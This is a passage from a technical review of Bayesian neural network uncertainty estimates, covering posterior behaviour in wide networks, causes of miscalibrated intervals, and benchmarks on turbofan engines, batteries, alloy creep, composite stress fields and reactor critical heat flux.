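A common objection to Gaussian priors is that nobody knows what they imply about a large network. Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, studied what happens to the posterior when a network has more units than it needs. Their simplest case is a linear network with one input and M hidden units,

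f(x) = Σ uᵢwᵢx.

The data determine only β, the sum of the M products uᵢwᵢ. Among networks that fit equally well, each weight has a posterior mean of zero, and the covariance between uᵢ and wᵢ is β/M. As M grows, the variance of each weight approaches its prior variance.

With 100 units, a prior standard deviation of 1 and β = 1, each pair of weights has a correlation of only about 0.01, but the 100 covariances add up to exactly 1, the slope needed to fit the data. The network's learning is therefore almost invisible when the weights are examined one by one or in pairs. A mean-field approximation sets these covariances to zero, so it must move the means of the weights instead, which incurs the growing penalty that made the wide networks of Coker and colleagues return to the prior.

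Kobialka and colleagues prove a related result about spare units in networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units. If k units together do the work of one, their shares follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for proportions, with parameter (p + 1)/2 for p inputs. With two units, each share averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points for five inputs and 2 for 540 inputs. The proof covers networks close to the best-fitting ones with the smallest weights, so it describes only part of the posterior.

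Moving strength from one copy of a unit to another changes neither the predictions nor the overall size of the weights, so equally good networks form connected surfaces instead of isolated peaks. Kobialka and colleagues drew up to 10 million samples and found that the posterior became less fragmented as they added units. This helps explain why chains started from trained networks work better than the older picture of separate peaks suggests. The results also give some justification for the Gaussian prior, since the distributions of individual weights in large networks keep its shape. However, those distributions do not show how the weights vary together, which determines the width of the predictive interval.

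### Three causes of a bad interval

If 95% intervals contain only 80% of outcomes, the cause could be a poor approximation, a wrong prior or likelihood, or a sampler that has not converged. Each cause has a different remedy, and the experiments above suggest ways to distinguish them.

If the approximation is making the intervals wrong, a long sampling run on the same model will give different ones. In Yao and colleagues' second problem, replacing Bayes by Backprop with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the same model raised coverage from 46% to 86%. When the full network is too large to sample, an engineer can compare the methods on a smaller one, but may then miss errors that grow with width.

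If the sampled intervals are also bad, the prior or the likelihood may be wrong. Artificial data can help identify the cause, as they did for Wenzel and colleagues. An engineer can draw a network from the prior, generate outcomes from it, fit the model to them and count how many new outcomes from the same network fall inside the intervals. Over many repetitions, exact 95% intervals must contain 95% of the new outcomes. If the method passes this test but fails on real engines, the prior or the likelihood is wrong, and a better sampler will not help.

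A sampler that has not converged is the hardest cause to rule out. The usual check, R-hat, compares the spread between chains with the spread within them and equals 1 if they match. A value of 1.1 means that, for long chains, the variance between the chains' averages is about a fifth of the variance within a chain. In the 512-processor experiment, R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities for photographs and 98% of those for film reviews. R-hat was very large for some weights, so the chains had explored different regions of weight space even though most of their predictions agreed.

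Lucius Bushnaq argues in the blog post *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training* that the sampler did not cover the posterior properly. Bushnaq cites one warning sign, that the sampled networks generalised worse than ordinarily trained ones, but this sign is ambiguous. The sampled networks did better than a single trained network on ordinary test photographs, and according to the proof about constant sums, even the exact posterior can do badly on corrupted ones. Bushnaq's conclusion could still be right, because three chains that agree may all have missed the same region. Sommer and Rügamer do not guarantee convergence for large networks, and they call sampling a better approximation, which is a weaker claim than calling it a reference.

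Errors in the prior and the approximation can also cancel. In the cubic example of Yao and colleagues, the prior allowed too many curves and the approximation excluded too many, and the combination scored better than the exact posterior. A team that replaced only the approximation with a more accurate sampler would see its score fall and might wrongly blame the sampler.

### From photographs to engines

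Most of these experiments use image classification, which produces no predictive intervals whose width could be checked. The regression experiments use one-input curves and small tabular datasets such as the airfoil data, and none uses data from components run to failure. A reference posterior for the turbofan network looks feasible, since the network has fewer weights than the ResNet-20 whose posterior Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues sampled in 2021.

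More recent benchmarks don't fill this gap. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many uncertainty methods by their usefulness for particular tasks. A single network was highly competitive when a classifier could decline to answer its most uncertain cases, but deep ensembles were clearly better at recognising images from unfamiliar datasets. This helps in choosing a method, but it doesn't test whether a stated probability is right.

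Average distances are also too coarse for assessing predictions of rare failures. Even if the total variation for an engine were only 0.001, one method could predict a 0.1% chance of failure on the next flight and the other a 0% chance. For a part whose permitted failure probability is one in 100,000, all the distances in the 2021 table are far too large to show that an approximation is precise enough.

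The most important difference between the image experiments and run-to-failure prediction may be in the likelihood. The image experiments treat each photograph as an independent observation, which is roughly true. Run-to-failure data consist of many windows from a few engines, but the usual likelihood still treats the windows as independent. Suppose engine lives have a standard deviation of 10 flights, and each of 33 training engines supplies 1,000 windows that share that engine's deviation from the average. The 33 engines give an estimate of the average life with a standard deviation of 1.7 flights. Treating the 33,000 windows as independent understates this as 0.055 flights, and even a perfect sampler would reproduce the error. Correcting it would take a temperature of about 1,000, whereas temperatures of one or below worked best in all the image experiments.

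## Benchmarks on engines and batteries run to failure

When a component has run to failure, its record gives the true remaining life at every earlier moment. Benchmarks on such records can therefore show whether a model's prediction intervals contain the true outcomes, which a comparison with a reference posterior cannot. But they test the likelihood, the training and the approximation together, so the cause of a bad interval is harder to find. Operators rarely let engines fail, so most of these benchmarks use engines that NASA simulated.

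### The simulated engines

C-MAPSS, short for Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation, is NASA's computer model of a turbofan and also the usual name for a dataset from 2008. For every flight, the dataset gives three operating settings and 21 sensor readings. The training records continue until each engine fails. The test records stop earlier, and the network must predict how many flights each engine has left. Della Libera and colleagues describe the dataset's four subsets as follows.

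| Subset | Training engines | Test engines | Operating conditions | Kinds of fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| FD002 | 260 | 259 | 6 | 1 |
| FD003 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| FD004 | 249 | 248 | 6 | 2 |

Many researchers cap the remaining life at 125 flights because they assume the engines are healthy at first and wear only later. An engine with 200 flights left then counts as having 125. If the cap also applies to the test set, as in Della Libera and colleagues' experiments, a network can score well on healthy engines just by always predicting 125 for them.

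N-CMAPSS, released in 2021, is more realistic. The older simulations cover only standard cruise, and the onset of a fault does not depend on how the engine has flown. The new ones take their flight conditions from recordings made on board a commercial jet, include climb and descent, and simulate the whole history of wear. They give a reading every second, but for far fewer engines. The five subsets that Basora and colleagues chose contain 54 engines, 33 for development and 21 for testing. Each engine flies routes of only one length, either short, medium or long. Its remaining life stays at a constant value, specific to that engine, until wear sets in, and then falls by one with each flight.

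### Six methods on one network

Basora and colleagues used the same convolutional network for all six methods. They tried 60 combinations of settings for each method, then trained each one five times from different random starts. They trained the heteroscedastic network ten times so that each ensemble could pool five of those runs. Three of the methods are variational: radial sampling, mean-field inference with the local reparameterisation trick, and mean-field inference with Flipout. The table gives averages over the runs, and lower is better in every column.

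| Method | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error | Root mean square error (flights) | Sharpness (flights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 2.372 | 0.063 | 8.16 | 10.68 |
| MC dropout | 2.396 | 0.071 | 8.47 | 11.28 |
| Heteroscedastic network | 2.516 | 0.049 | 8.28 | 8.73 |
| Radial | 3.181 | 0.051 | 8.62 | 9.47 |
| Local reparameterisation | 4.553 | 0.076 | 8.55 | 9.03 |
| Flipout | 5.007 | 0.089 | 8.24 | 8.58 |

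The networks' point predictions are almost equally accurate, but their intervals differ in quality. The heteroscedastic network, which has no distribution over its weights, beats all three variational networks on negative log-likelihood and at least matches them on calibration error. It also trained in 1.4 hours, compared with 6.8 to 20.6 hours for the variational networks.

Some of this gap comes from the tuning. Basora and colleagues chose the settings of the variational networks by the evidence lower bound, but those of the heteroscedastic network and MC dropout by negative log-likelihood, the score in the first column. Local reparameterisation and Flipout fit the same family of distributions using the same bound, so the difference between their results must come from the settings and the optimisation. The score for local reparameterisation had a standard deviation of 2.0 between runs,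 compared with 0.02 for MC dropout. Basora and colleagues also say that local reparameterisation is not valid for layers that share weights, such as convolutions.

### Why some intervals are too narrow and others too wide

The calibration curves show that local reparameterisation and Flipout are overconfident, while MC dropout and the ensemble are underconfident, especially from the middle of an engine's life onwards. Flipout's predicted variance is large enough on average, since its sharpness of 8.58 flights is slightly larger than its root mean square error of 8.24, but it is too small where its errors are large. Flipout's negative log-likelihood is 5.0. It would be at most 3.5 if every window had the same standard deviation of 8.24 flights, chosen in hindsight, so varying the standard deviation from window to window made the score worse.

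Engine 13 of the third subset accounts for much of the poor result. The variational networks gave it the narrowest intervals of any test engine, and those intervals were badly calibrated. Basora and colleagues suggest that a training engine appeared to wear similarly but had a different lifespan. A few large errors with narrow intervals can dominate the average negative log-likelihood. If 5% of windows had a predicted standard deviation of 2 flights and an error of 15, their squared errors alone would add 1.4 to that average.

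The width of the ensemble's predictions is harder to explain. For any window, the members' average squared error equals the ensemble's squared error plus the variance of the members' means. The heteroscedastic networks have a mean squared error of 68.5 and the ensembles 66.6, so the variance of the members' means should be about 2. The ensembles' average predicted variance should exceed the single networks' by the same amount, but it is 114 against 76, a gap of 38. This may be because the ensembles include two anomalous training runs that Basora and colleagues discarded when they scored the single networks. If the gap were 2, the ensemble's sharpness would be about 8.8 flights, close to its error. The result is therefore weak evidence that ensembles are underconfident in general.

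Calibration also differed between routes, which the overall calibration error doesn't show. On short routes, MC dropout and the ensemble gave intervals that were too wide. The heteroscedastic and variational networks were very well calibrated on short routes but far too confident on long ones. Long routes supplied 62% of the training windows, so a shortage of data can't explain the overconfidence.

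The choice of validation data may have contributed. Basora and colleagues set aside a random 10% of the development windows for validation, so the training and validation sets contain windows from the same 33 engines. A network that learns to recognise individual engines would do well on such a validation set, but the variance it learns would be too small for a new engine. Setting aside whole engines would avoid this, though it would leave fewer for training.

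### Unfamiliar engines and unfamiliar routes

Three of the test engines have components that wear along paths outside the range of the development data. All six methods made large errors on these engines yet reported slightly less uncertainty for them than for the other test engines, which is the most worrying result for a safety case. Calibration on these engines was among the worst, particularly with the variational and heteroscedastic networks.

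The comparison with the other engines is a little unfair, because those include the fourth subset, the only one with fan faults. Every method gave that subset the widest intervals. It also had the largest errors and predicted variances on the training data, so Basora and colleagues conclude that its wear is harder to predict. Without that subset, the predictions for the three unfamiliar engines might not look unusually certain, but their intervals were still too narrow for their errors. The networks thus predicted high uncertainty for difficult data of a kind they had trained on, but not for unfamiliar wear.

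An earlier experiment seems to contradict this. In *Uncertainty-Aware Remaining Useful Life Predictors*, Biggio, Wieland and colleagues (2021) trained deep Gaussian processes on six engines from the second subset and tested them on three others. These models feed the outputs of one layer of Gaussian processes into the next. One of the test engines, engine 14, flew shorter and lower routes than the training engines. Late in its life, when signs of a fault are clearer, the predictions for it were more uncertain than those for engines 11 and 15, as an operator would want.

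But engine 11 of that subset is one of the three with unfamiliar wear. Nemani and colleagues used the same six training engines and three test engines, and also found overconfident predictions, most of all for engine 11. The difference is likely because altitude and speed are inputs to the network, so an unfamiliar route appears directly in the data. The network has to infer wear from its effects on the sensors, and may map an unfamiliar kind of wear to features it has already learned. This explanation is a guess, because there is only one engine of each kind.

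### The last flights before failure

Accuracy matters most just before failure, and the predictions of all six methods became more accurate and more certain as the engines aged. For the variational networks, however, calibration error and negative log-likelihood rose sharply at the end. Basora and colleagues call this miscalibration anomalous in the journal version of January 2025. They do not explain it, but negative log-likelihood penalizes small errors more heavily when the predicted uncertainty is small. An error of 4 flights gives a negative log-likelihood of 3.3 if the predicted standard deviation is 10 flights, and 8.9 if it is 1. An interval of ± 2 flights that misses the true value by another two is also serious for an operator when only five flights are left.

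The ensemble's uncertainty fell until about 70% of engine life and then rose, mainly because of two engines with fan faults. Higher uncertainty late in life is safer than excessive confidence, but it makes the warning less useful when a decision is due.

Basora and colleagues also removed the most uncertain predictions step by step. The error on the remaining predictions fell for all six methods, with no significant difference between the methods. This suggests that even badly calibrated uncertainty can help decide which predictions need a second opinion. But uncertainty and error both shrink as an engine ages, so removing predictions for the youngest engines first might produce much of the same trend.

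### How many independent tests the benchmark contains

The 144,015 test windows come from 21 engines, an average of 6,858 each. If the network misjudges how fast an engine wears, it will probably make a similar error in thousands of windows. The effective number of independent tests is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of windows, m the number per engine, and ρ the correlation between two windows of the same engine in whether their intervals contain the outcome. If the true coverage is 95%, the standard error of the estimated coverage is the square root of 0.95 × 0.05 divided by this effective number.

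| Correlation ρ | Effective number of tests | Standard error of coverage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 144,015 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 2,070 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 210 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 42 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 21 | 4.8 |

The last row covers the case of one outcome per engine. A method with 95% coverage would miss about one of the 21 test engines on average, but three or more in 8% of such test sets. A method with only 85% coverage would miss at most one engine in 15% of them. Twenty-one engines are therefore too few to certify a 95% interval, and far too few for the 99.9% intervals that a safety case might need.

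The calibration errors in the main table are also less precise than their three decimals suggest. If each engine effectively provided only one outcome, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically have a calibration error of about 0.09, as large as Flipout's. If outcomes from the same engine had a correlation of 0.1, the error would be about 0.03. The differences between methods are more reliable than the individual values because all six methods were tested on the same engines. But the standard deviations that Basora and colleagues report come from repeated training runs scored on those 21 engines, so they don't measure how the ranking might change with another 21. The influence of a single engine on the variational scores suggests that it could change considerably.

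C-MAPSS is better in this respect despite its simpler physics. Its usual test uses one window from each of 707 engines, so an estimate of 95% coverage has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points.

### Batteries and the settings of MC dropout

Batteries are cheap enough to run to failure in large numbers. Nemani and colleagues used 169 lithium-ion cells, counting each as failed when its capacity fell to 80% of nominal. The networks predict each cell's life from its first 100 charging cycles, before most cells show much wear. Their input is the change in the curve of discharge capacity against voltage between cycles 10 and 100. The networks have about 113,000 weights but train on only 41 cells. The remaining cells form three test sets of 43, 40 and 45, and the third set differs most from the training cells.

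Nemani and colleagues compared MC dropout with an ensemble of 15 heteroscedastic networks, a Gaussian process and a hybrid network. The hybrid has a Gaussian process as its last layer and limits how much the earlier layers can distort distances between inputs. The table gives averages over ten runs, with calibration error in percentage points.

| Method | Test set | Root mean square error (cycles) | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
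|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | First | 137 | 5.4 | 10.5 |
| MC dropout | First | 150 | 14.3 | 24.4 |
| Hybrid network | First | 148 | 5.7 | 21.5 |
| Gaussian process | First | 141 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| Deep ensemble | Third | 184 | 5.7 | 9.8 |
| MC dropout | Third | 195 | 9.2 | 22.6 |
| Hybrid network | Third | 259 | 5.9 | 9.3 |
| Gaussian process | Third | 407 | 6.4 | 8.0 |

On the third test set, the Gaussian process had the lowest calibration error but by far the worst predictions, and its intervals were very wide. The ensemble's error was 68 cycles on the training cells and between 137 and 205 on the test sets, so a variance learned from training errors alone would be much too small for new cells. Even so, the ensemble was underconfident here. Nemani and colleagues prefer underconfidence to overconfidence for batteries because it is safer for users.

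MC dropout was overconfident. If all its predictions on the first test set had the same standard deviation, its score of 14.3 would put that deviation at about 33 cycles, less than a quarter of its actual error. Basora and colleagues found the opposite for engines, but their version of MC dropout was quite different. The battery network drops 10% of its units and outputs only a predicted life, so its interval covers only epistemic uncertainty. The turbofan network drops 24% and also outputs a variance. The search for its dropout rate excluded values below 20%, so it may have missed a better-calibrated setting. The interval's width depends on the chosen dropout rate, as Osband's objection implies, so neither result describes MC dropout in general.

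In Nemani and colleagues' turbofan comparison, MC dropout was again overconfident on all three test engines, with a negative log-likelihood of 2.8 to 4.2, compared with 1.8 to 2.3 for the ensemble. Adding a variance output does not guarantee good intervals. Biggio and colleagues' dropout network had a variance output and a dropout rate of 46%, and it scored 4.26, while the best deep Gaussian process scored 3.10 with almost the same point accuracy.

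Biggio and colleagues trained that Gaussian process on a different objective from the ordinary evidence lower bound, which they found gave worse uncertainty estimates. The bound's data term scores each sampled function against the data separately, so epistemic variance can only lower the score. The final prediction, however, adds epistemic variance to the noise variance, which can make an observed outcome more probable. The replacement objective scores the outcome under the combined variance, so training and prediction treat the two variances in the same way. The bound for a Bayesian neural network with Gaussian noise has the same mismatch, so training may attribute errors to noise even where more data would remove them.

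### Particles and samplers on C-MAPSS

Della Libera and colleagues compared Stein variational gradient descent (with ten particles), Bayes by Backprop (with ten weight draws) and ordinary training on C-MAPSS. The table gives the root mean square error, in flights, for a network with three hidden layers of 100 units, averaged over ten runs.

| Subset | Ordinary training | Bayes by Backprop | Stein particles |
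|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 13.2 |
| FD002 | 38.9 | 19.2 | 18.3 |
| FD003 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 12.3 |
| FD004 | 36.2 | 21.8 | 21.0 |

The particles predicted best on every subset. Ordinary training had large errors on FD002 and FD004 that varied greatly between runs, which suggests that some runs failed to train properly. With a small convolutional network, the particles' advantage over ordinary training nearly disappeared, and Bayes by Backprop did much worse than either method on FD001 and FD003.

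These are errors of point predictions, and Della Libera and colleagues did not measure coverage or calibration. They observe that the particles tend to give narrower predictive distributions than Bayes by Backprop, and interpret this as a sign of faster convergence to a more accurate solution. The particles do improve accuracy, but the narrower distributions could also be an error, since a few particles with a poorly chosen kernel width can understate the posterior's spread.

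They did find a practical use for the spread, which was to lower each prediction by its standard deviation multiplied by the share of training predictions that were too late. If the standard deviation is 10 flights and 40% of training predictions were too late, the prediction is lowered by 4 flights. This correction consistently improved a score that penalises late predictions more than early ones. Because it always makes predictions earlier, subtracting a constant from every prediction might give some of the same benefit.

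In *Utilizing uncertainty information in remaining useful life estimation via Bayesian neural networks*, Benker, Furtner and colleagues (2021) came closest to a reference posterior for run-to-failure data. They trained dense and convolutional networks on C-MAPSS with both Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Bayes by Backprop. According to Basora and colleagues, Benker's group estimated aleatoric uncertainty afterwards as a Gaussian and used the uncertainty to improve their life predictions. On FD001, Della Libera and colleagues' version of the dense network has about 62,000 weights, a third as many as the N-CMAPSS network, so sampling on run-to-failure data is feasible at a realistic size. Measuring how much the mean-field approximation in Bayes by Backprop distorts the intervals would require comparing the two methods' epistemic variances engine by engine, after checking that the sampler had converged.

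### A reported coverage of 93.5% to 95.2%

*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (Sharma, 2025) reports the most impressive coverage figures, with 95% intervals that contained between 93.5% and 95.2% of outcomes on the four C-MAPSS subsets. Sharma attributes this to a "Bayesian output layer", but the layer has fixed weights and outputs a mean and a variance, so the model is a heteroscedastic network with no epistemic term. Basora and colleagues list several earlier papers that applied this approach to C-MAPSS, although Sharma claims it is new there.

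The reported numbers are hard to reconcile. On FD001, the average predicted standard deviation is 8.4 flights, while the root mean square error is 16.2 in the best run and 17.3 on average. If the errors were Gaussian and every prediction had the average standard deviation, about 69% of outcomes in the best run would fall inside the 95% intervals. Sharma also caps the logarithm of the variance at 3, which limits the standard deviation to 4.5 flights unless the network predicts life in other units. At other probability levels, coverage was off by up to 7 percentage points. Even if the figures are right, coverage measured on 100 test engines has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 95% coverage from 92%.

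Sharma's training loss also shifts the predictive distribution. It weights an example by 2.5 if fewer than 30 flights are left, by 1.5 between 30 and 80, and by 1 otherwise. If engines with the same readings are equally likely to last 25 or 35 flights, the best prediction under these weights is 28.75 flights instead of 30. On FD001, 65% of the predictions were too low. This bias towards early warnings may be sensible for maintenance, but a distribution fitted this way no longer estimates the actual probabilities of failure.

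### What the benchmarks can tell about the theorems

For linear models, the mean-field approximation gives intervals that are on average too wide at the training inputs. The variational networks in the turbofan benchmark were instead overconfident, even on the long routes that dominate the training data. This does not contradict the theorem for linear models, which compares the epistemic variance with that of the exact posterior. When Basora and colleagues broke down the uncertainty for two engines, the aleatoric part was much larger than the epistemic part, especially for the variational networks, so an error in the epistemic part would barely change the total.

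The exact posterior would probably be overconfident too, because the likelihood treats windows from the same engine as independent. In the earlier example with 33 engines, this made the standard deviation of the average life about 30 times too small. A mean-field approximation that doubled that standard deviation would still leave it about 15 times too small.

A cause common to all six methods, such as the features that the network learns, is at least as likely as the mean-field approximation to explain the narrow intervals on unfamiliar engines. The intervals are consistent with proofs that mean-field approximations can miss uncertainty away from the data, but the heteroscedastic network and the ensemble failed on the same engines, and the proofs cover neither.

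The variational networks also showed no sign of ignoring the data, which certain very wide mean-field networks provably do. The proof does not cover networks with rectified linear units, such as this one. Basora and colleagues trained the network in the ordinary way for five epochs before variational training, and their search chose starting weight distributions 75 to 930 times narrower than the prior. If these widths changed little during training, the small epistemic variance may partly reflect the chosen widths rather than the data. Flipout started with the narrowest distributions and had the worst negative log-likelihood.

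Basora and colleagues propose a further test that leaves out one class of routes during training. If the networks were trained only on short and long routes, the medium routes would lie between two clusters of data, where Foong and colleagues found that mean-field inference and MC dropout underestimate uncertainty. Comparing the results with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the same network could separate errors caused by the approximation from errors caused by the model.

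## Comparisons in materials, structures and nuclear reactors

Researchers in materials and reactor engineering can often sample the posterior, because many of their datasets contain only a few hundred specimens and a small network is enough. Where a physics code supplies the data, they can also compute the correct answer for any input, without measurement noise. Sampling and noise-free answers both make it easier to separate errors of the approximation from errors of the model than it was in the turbofan and battery benchmarks.

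### Creep life of alloys

Creep is the slow, permanent stretching of a metal under a load too small to deform it at once. It limits the life of hot components such as turbine blades and steam pipes. Li, Chang and colleagues (2023) predicted how long test specimens take to rupture in *Uncertainty Quantification in Multivariable Regression for Material Property Prediction*. Their data cover 617 specimens of stainless steel 316, 153 of nickel-based superalloys and 177 of titanium alloys. The inputs include the alloy's composition, the stress and the temperature, and the output is the base-10 logarithm of the life in hours. In each of five rounds, they trained on four-fifths of the specimens and tested on the rest.

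The study compared a Gaussian process with several kinds of network. The no-U-turn sampler drew 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of ten units (about 430 weights for the steel data). Variational inference used two layers of 100 units (about 12,000 weights). The deep ensemble had five small networks, and MC dropout removed half the units at each pass. The table gives the intervals' coverage and their average width on the logarithmic scale.

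| Method | Steel: coverage | Width | Nickel: coverage | Width | Titanium: coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo sampling | 92.7% | 0.30 | 92.8% | 0.61 | 94.9% | 1.77 |
| Gaussian process | 94.3% | 0.39 | 92.8% | 0.59 | 93.2% | 1.99 |
| Variational inference | 95.5% | 0.69 | 87.5% | 0.53 | 75.1% | 0.90 |
| Deep ensemble | 87.2% | 0.39 | 69.3% | 0.41 | 79.1% | 1.11 |
| MC dropout | 77.0% | 0.33 | 45.7% | 0.21 | 54.8% | 0.51 |

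A width of 0.30 means the top of the interval is twice the bottom. With a width of 1.77, the top is 59 times the bottom, so for a titanium part with a predicted life of 10,000 hours the interval runs from about 1,300 to 77,000 hours. Such an interval has the right coverage but is little help in deciding when to replace the part.

Li and colleagues conclude that Monte Carlo sampling is the most promising method and that it performs as well as or better than the Gaussian process. Among the networks, only sampling kept its coverage above 90% on all three alloys. Its advantage over the Gaussian process was smaller, with a root mean square error 17% lower on steel and about 5% lower on the other two alloys. With 153 specimens, an estimate of 95% coverage has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so the coverage figures are too imprecise to distinguish the two methods.

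The coverage figures also make the networks' uncertainty estimates look better than they are. Each network interval extends three standard deviations either side of the mean, which for a Gaussian would contain 99.7% of outcomes, but Li and colleagues compare its coverage with 95%. The standard deviation measures only disagreement among the sampled networks and leaves out noise. On steel, the sampled networks have an average standard deviation of about 0.05 and a root mean square error of 0.085. If the errors are Gaussian, an interval of ± 1.96 standard deviations would contain about 75% of outcomes, and the same calculation gives 77% for nickel and 80% for titanium. The wider interval partly made up for the missing noise on these alloys, but it might not on another.

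The comparison between sampling and variational inference doesn't isolate the effect of the approximation either, because the two methods used different networks and priors. The prior standard deviation of each weight was 1 for sampling and 0.06 for variational inference. If both networks use rectified linear units, predictions drawn from the prior have a standard deviation of about 30 on the logarithmic scale for sampling and about 0.07 for variational inference. The training set has only about 140 titanium specimens, so the prior still affects the posterior strongly. The poor coverage of variational inference on titanium could therefore come from its narrow prior as much as from the mean-field approximation.

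Li and colleagues also combined coverage and width into a single score, equal to 0.75 times the coverage plus 0.25 divided by the width. On nickel, the deep ensemble scored highest, at 1.45, although its intervals contained only 69% of outcomes. Sampling, with 93% coverage, scored 1.12.

They then added inputs computed from the physics of creep, such as a lifetime estimate from an established formula. On nickel, the sampled networks' error fell from 0.167 to 0.049 and their interval width from 0.61 to 0.20, while coverage stayed at 93%. On titanium, the networks agreed more closely, which narrowed the intervals from 1.77 to 1.09, but their error rose slightly, from 0.449 to 0.465, and coverage dropped from 95% to 87%.

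A last experiment used each model's predicted variance to select its training specimens. Learning was fastest with sampling on nickel and titanium and with the Gaussian process on steel, while variational inference did worst overall. Foong and colleagues saw a similar weakness in mean-field networks on the naval propulsion data.

### Stress fields in a composite and a polycrystal

Pasparakis, Graham-Brady and Shields (2024), in *Bayesian neural networks for predicting uncertainty in full-field material response*, predicted the stress at every point of a material from an image of its internal structure. They used a U-net, a convolutional network that shrinks an image step by step and then expands it back to its original size, here 128 by 128 pixels. The correct stress fields came from finite element analysis, which divides a material into small elements and solves the equations of elasticity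 for them. For each of two materials, they used 1,000 images for training, 100 for validation and 40 for testing.

One material was a composite of 20 stiff fibres in a softer matrix, stretched by 0.1%. Pasparakis and colleagues simulated 285 random arrangements of the fibres and added mirror images to bring the total to 1,140. Unless they kept all versions of an arrangement together in either the training set or the test set, most test images have a mirror image among the training images, which makes the test easier than one on new arrangements.

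They sampled the U-net with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, although its widest layer alone has about 1.2 million weights. Each of the 1,000 draws took 300 leapfrog steps, and the run lasted 66.5 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about two hours for Bayes by Backprop or MC dropout. They tried 16 MC dropout designs, with four placements of the dropout layers and rates from 0.01 to 0.2. The table gives the results on the composite, all in the same units of stress. The last column is the average pixel-by-pixel difference from the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo standard deviation.

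| Method | Mean absolute error | Average standard deviation | Difference from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.386 | 0.169 | – |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.404 | 0.208 | 0.044 |
| MC dropout, design closest to sampling | 0.462 | 0.172 | 0.042 |
| MC dropout, most accurate design | 0.452 | 0.349 | 0.180 |
| MC dropout, design farthest from sampling | 0.469 | 0.510 | 0.341 |

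The best MC dropout design came as close to the uncertainty sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as Bayes by Backprop did, but an engineer without the sampling run would not know which design that was. Choosing the most accurate design would give a standard deviation twice as large as the sampled one. The dropout rate mainly changed the size of the uncertainty, and the placement of the dropout layers changed where in the image it appeared. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Bayes by Backprop were both most uncertain where the stress was high and near the fibre surfaces, where one would expect errors, while MC dropout was often most uncertain elsewhere.

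The test was somewhat unfair to MC dropout, because Gal and Ghahramani's Bayesian interpretation requires training with dropout, and Pasparakis and colleagues added the dropout layers to a network they had already trained. At a dropout rate of 0.01, the error on the second material was almost identical for all four placements and equal to that of the plain network, as expected if the weights had not changed.

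The sampled posterior is also a weaker reference than the one in the 512-processor experiment. Pasparakis and colleagues centred its prior on the trained weights, so they used the training data twice, whereas the prior for Bayes by Backprop was centred on zero. They ran a single chain without a warm-up and illustrated its mixing with the paths of two weights. For Bayes by Backprop, they scaled the prior penalty so that the two terms of the loss were similar in size, which affects the width of its intervals. Close agreement between the two methods is encouraging, but the methods approximated different posteriors.

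Because the correct stress is known, one can check the sampled reference too. Its average epistemic standard deviation of 0.169 and the assumed noise of 0.1 combine to about 0.20. If the predictions were calibrated and Gaussian, the mean absolute error would be about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.16, but it was 0.39. Even the sampled intervals therefore appear to be less than half as wide as they should be. Pasparakis and colleagues do not report the intervals' coverage, which would have shown this.

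The other material was a polycrystal, a metal made of 20 grains with different orientations. Its network used filters of 9 by 9 pixels instead of 3 by 3, which gave it about nine times as many weights. Pasparakis and colleagues therefore judged Hamiltonian Monte Carlo infeasible. Bayes by Backprop had a mean absolute error of 0.024, compared with 0.039 for the plain network and 0.036 to 0.039 for the dropout designs. Its average standard deviation was 0.023. A calibrated Gaussian with that standard deviation would have a mean absolute error of 0.018, so Bayes by Backprop was only moderately overconfident. The standard deviations from MC dropout ranged from 0.005 to 0.065, again depending on the design.

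### Critical heat flux: the data and the benchmark

Critical heat flux is the heat load at which boiling stops cooling a surface well. If the flow is mostly liquid, a blanket of steam forms between the wall and the water (departure from nucleate boiling). If the flow is mostly vapour, the thin film of water on the wall disappears (dryout). In a reactor, either can overheat the metal cladding around the fuel and make it fail.

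The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has published 24,579 measurements of critical heat flux, collected over 70 years from about 60 sources. In each experiment, water flowed through a uniformly heated tube. The records give the tube's diameter and heated length, the pressure, the flow rate, the inlet temperature and the outlet vapour content. An expert group of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency uses these data for an international machine learning benchmark. In *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification*, Cazzola, Ghione and colleagues (2026) report root mean square errors on these data of 66% for the Biasi correlation, an older empirical formula, 36% for the look-up table widely used in the nuclear industry, and 10% to 12% for recent neural networks.

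### Ensembles and Bayesian networks for dryout

Furlong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*, kept only dryout measurements within the range where the Biasi and Bowring formulas are valid, which left 7,350 for training and about 920 for testing. The formulas have mean errors of about 7% in that range. To test the effect of scarce data, they also trained every model on just nine measurements.

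The study compared an ensemble of 20 networks, a Bayesian network trained with Flipout, and a deep Gaussian process. Each method had a pure version, which predicts the heat flux directly, and hybrid versions, which predict the error of one of the formulas and add it to the formula's result. The table gives the mean error and the mean predicted standard deviation as percentages of the heat flux.

| Method | Error, 7,350 points | Standard deviation | Error, 9 points | Standard deviation |
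|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 1.9 | 1.5 | 35.4 | 23.5 |
| Ensemble with Biasi | 1.8 | 1.3 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| Bayesian network | 2.8 | 3.8 | 89.6 | 57.8 |
| Bayesian network with Biasi | 2.8 | 3.9 | 9.6 | 12.1 |
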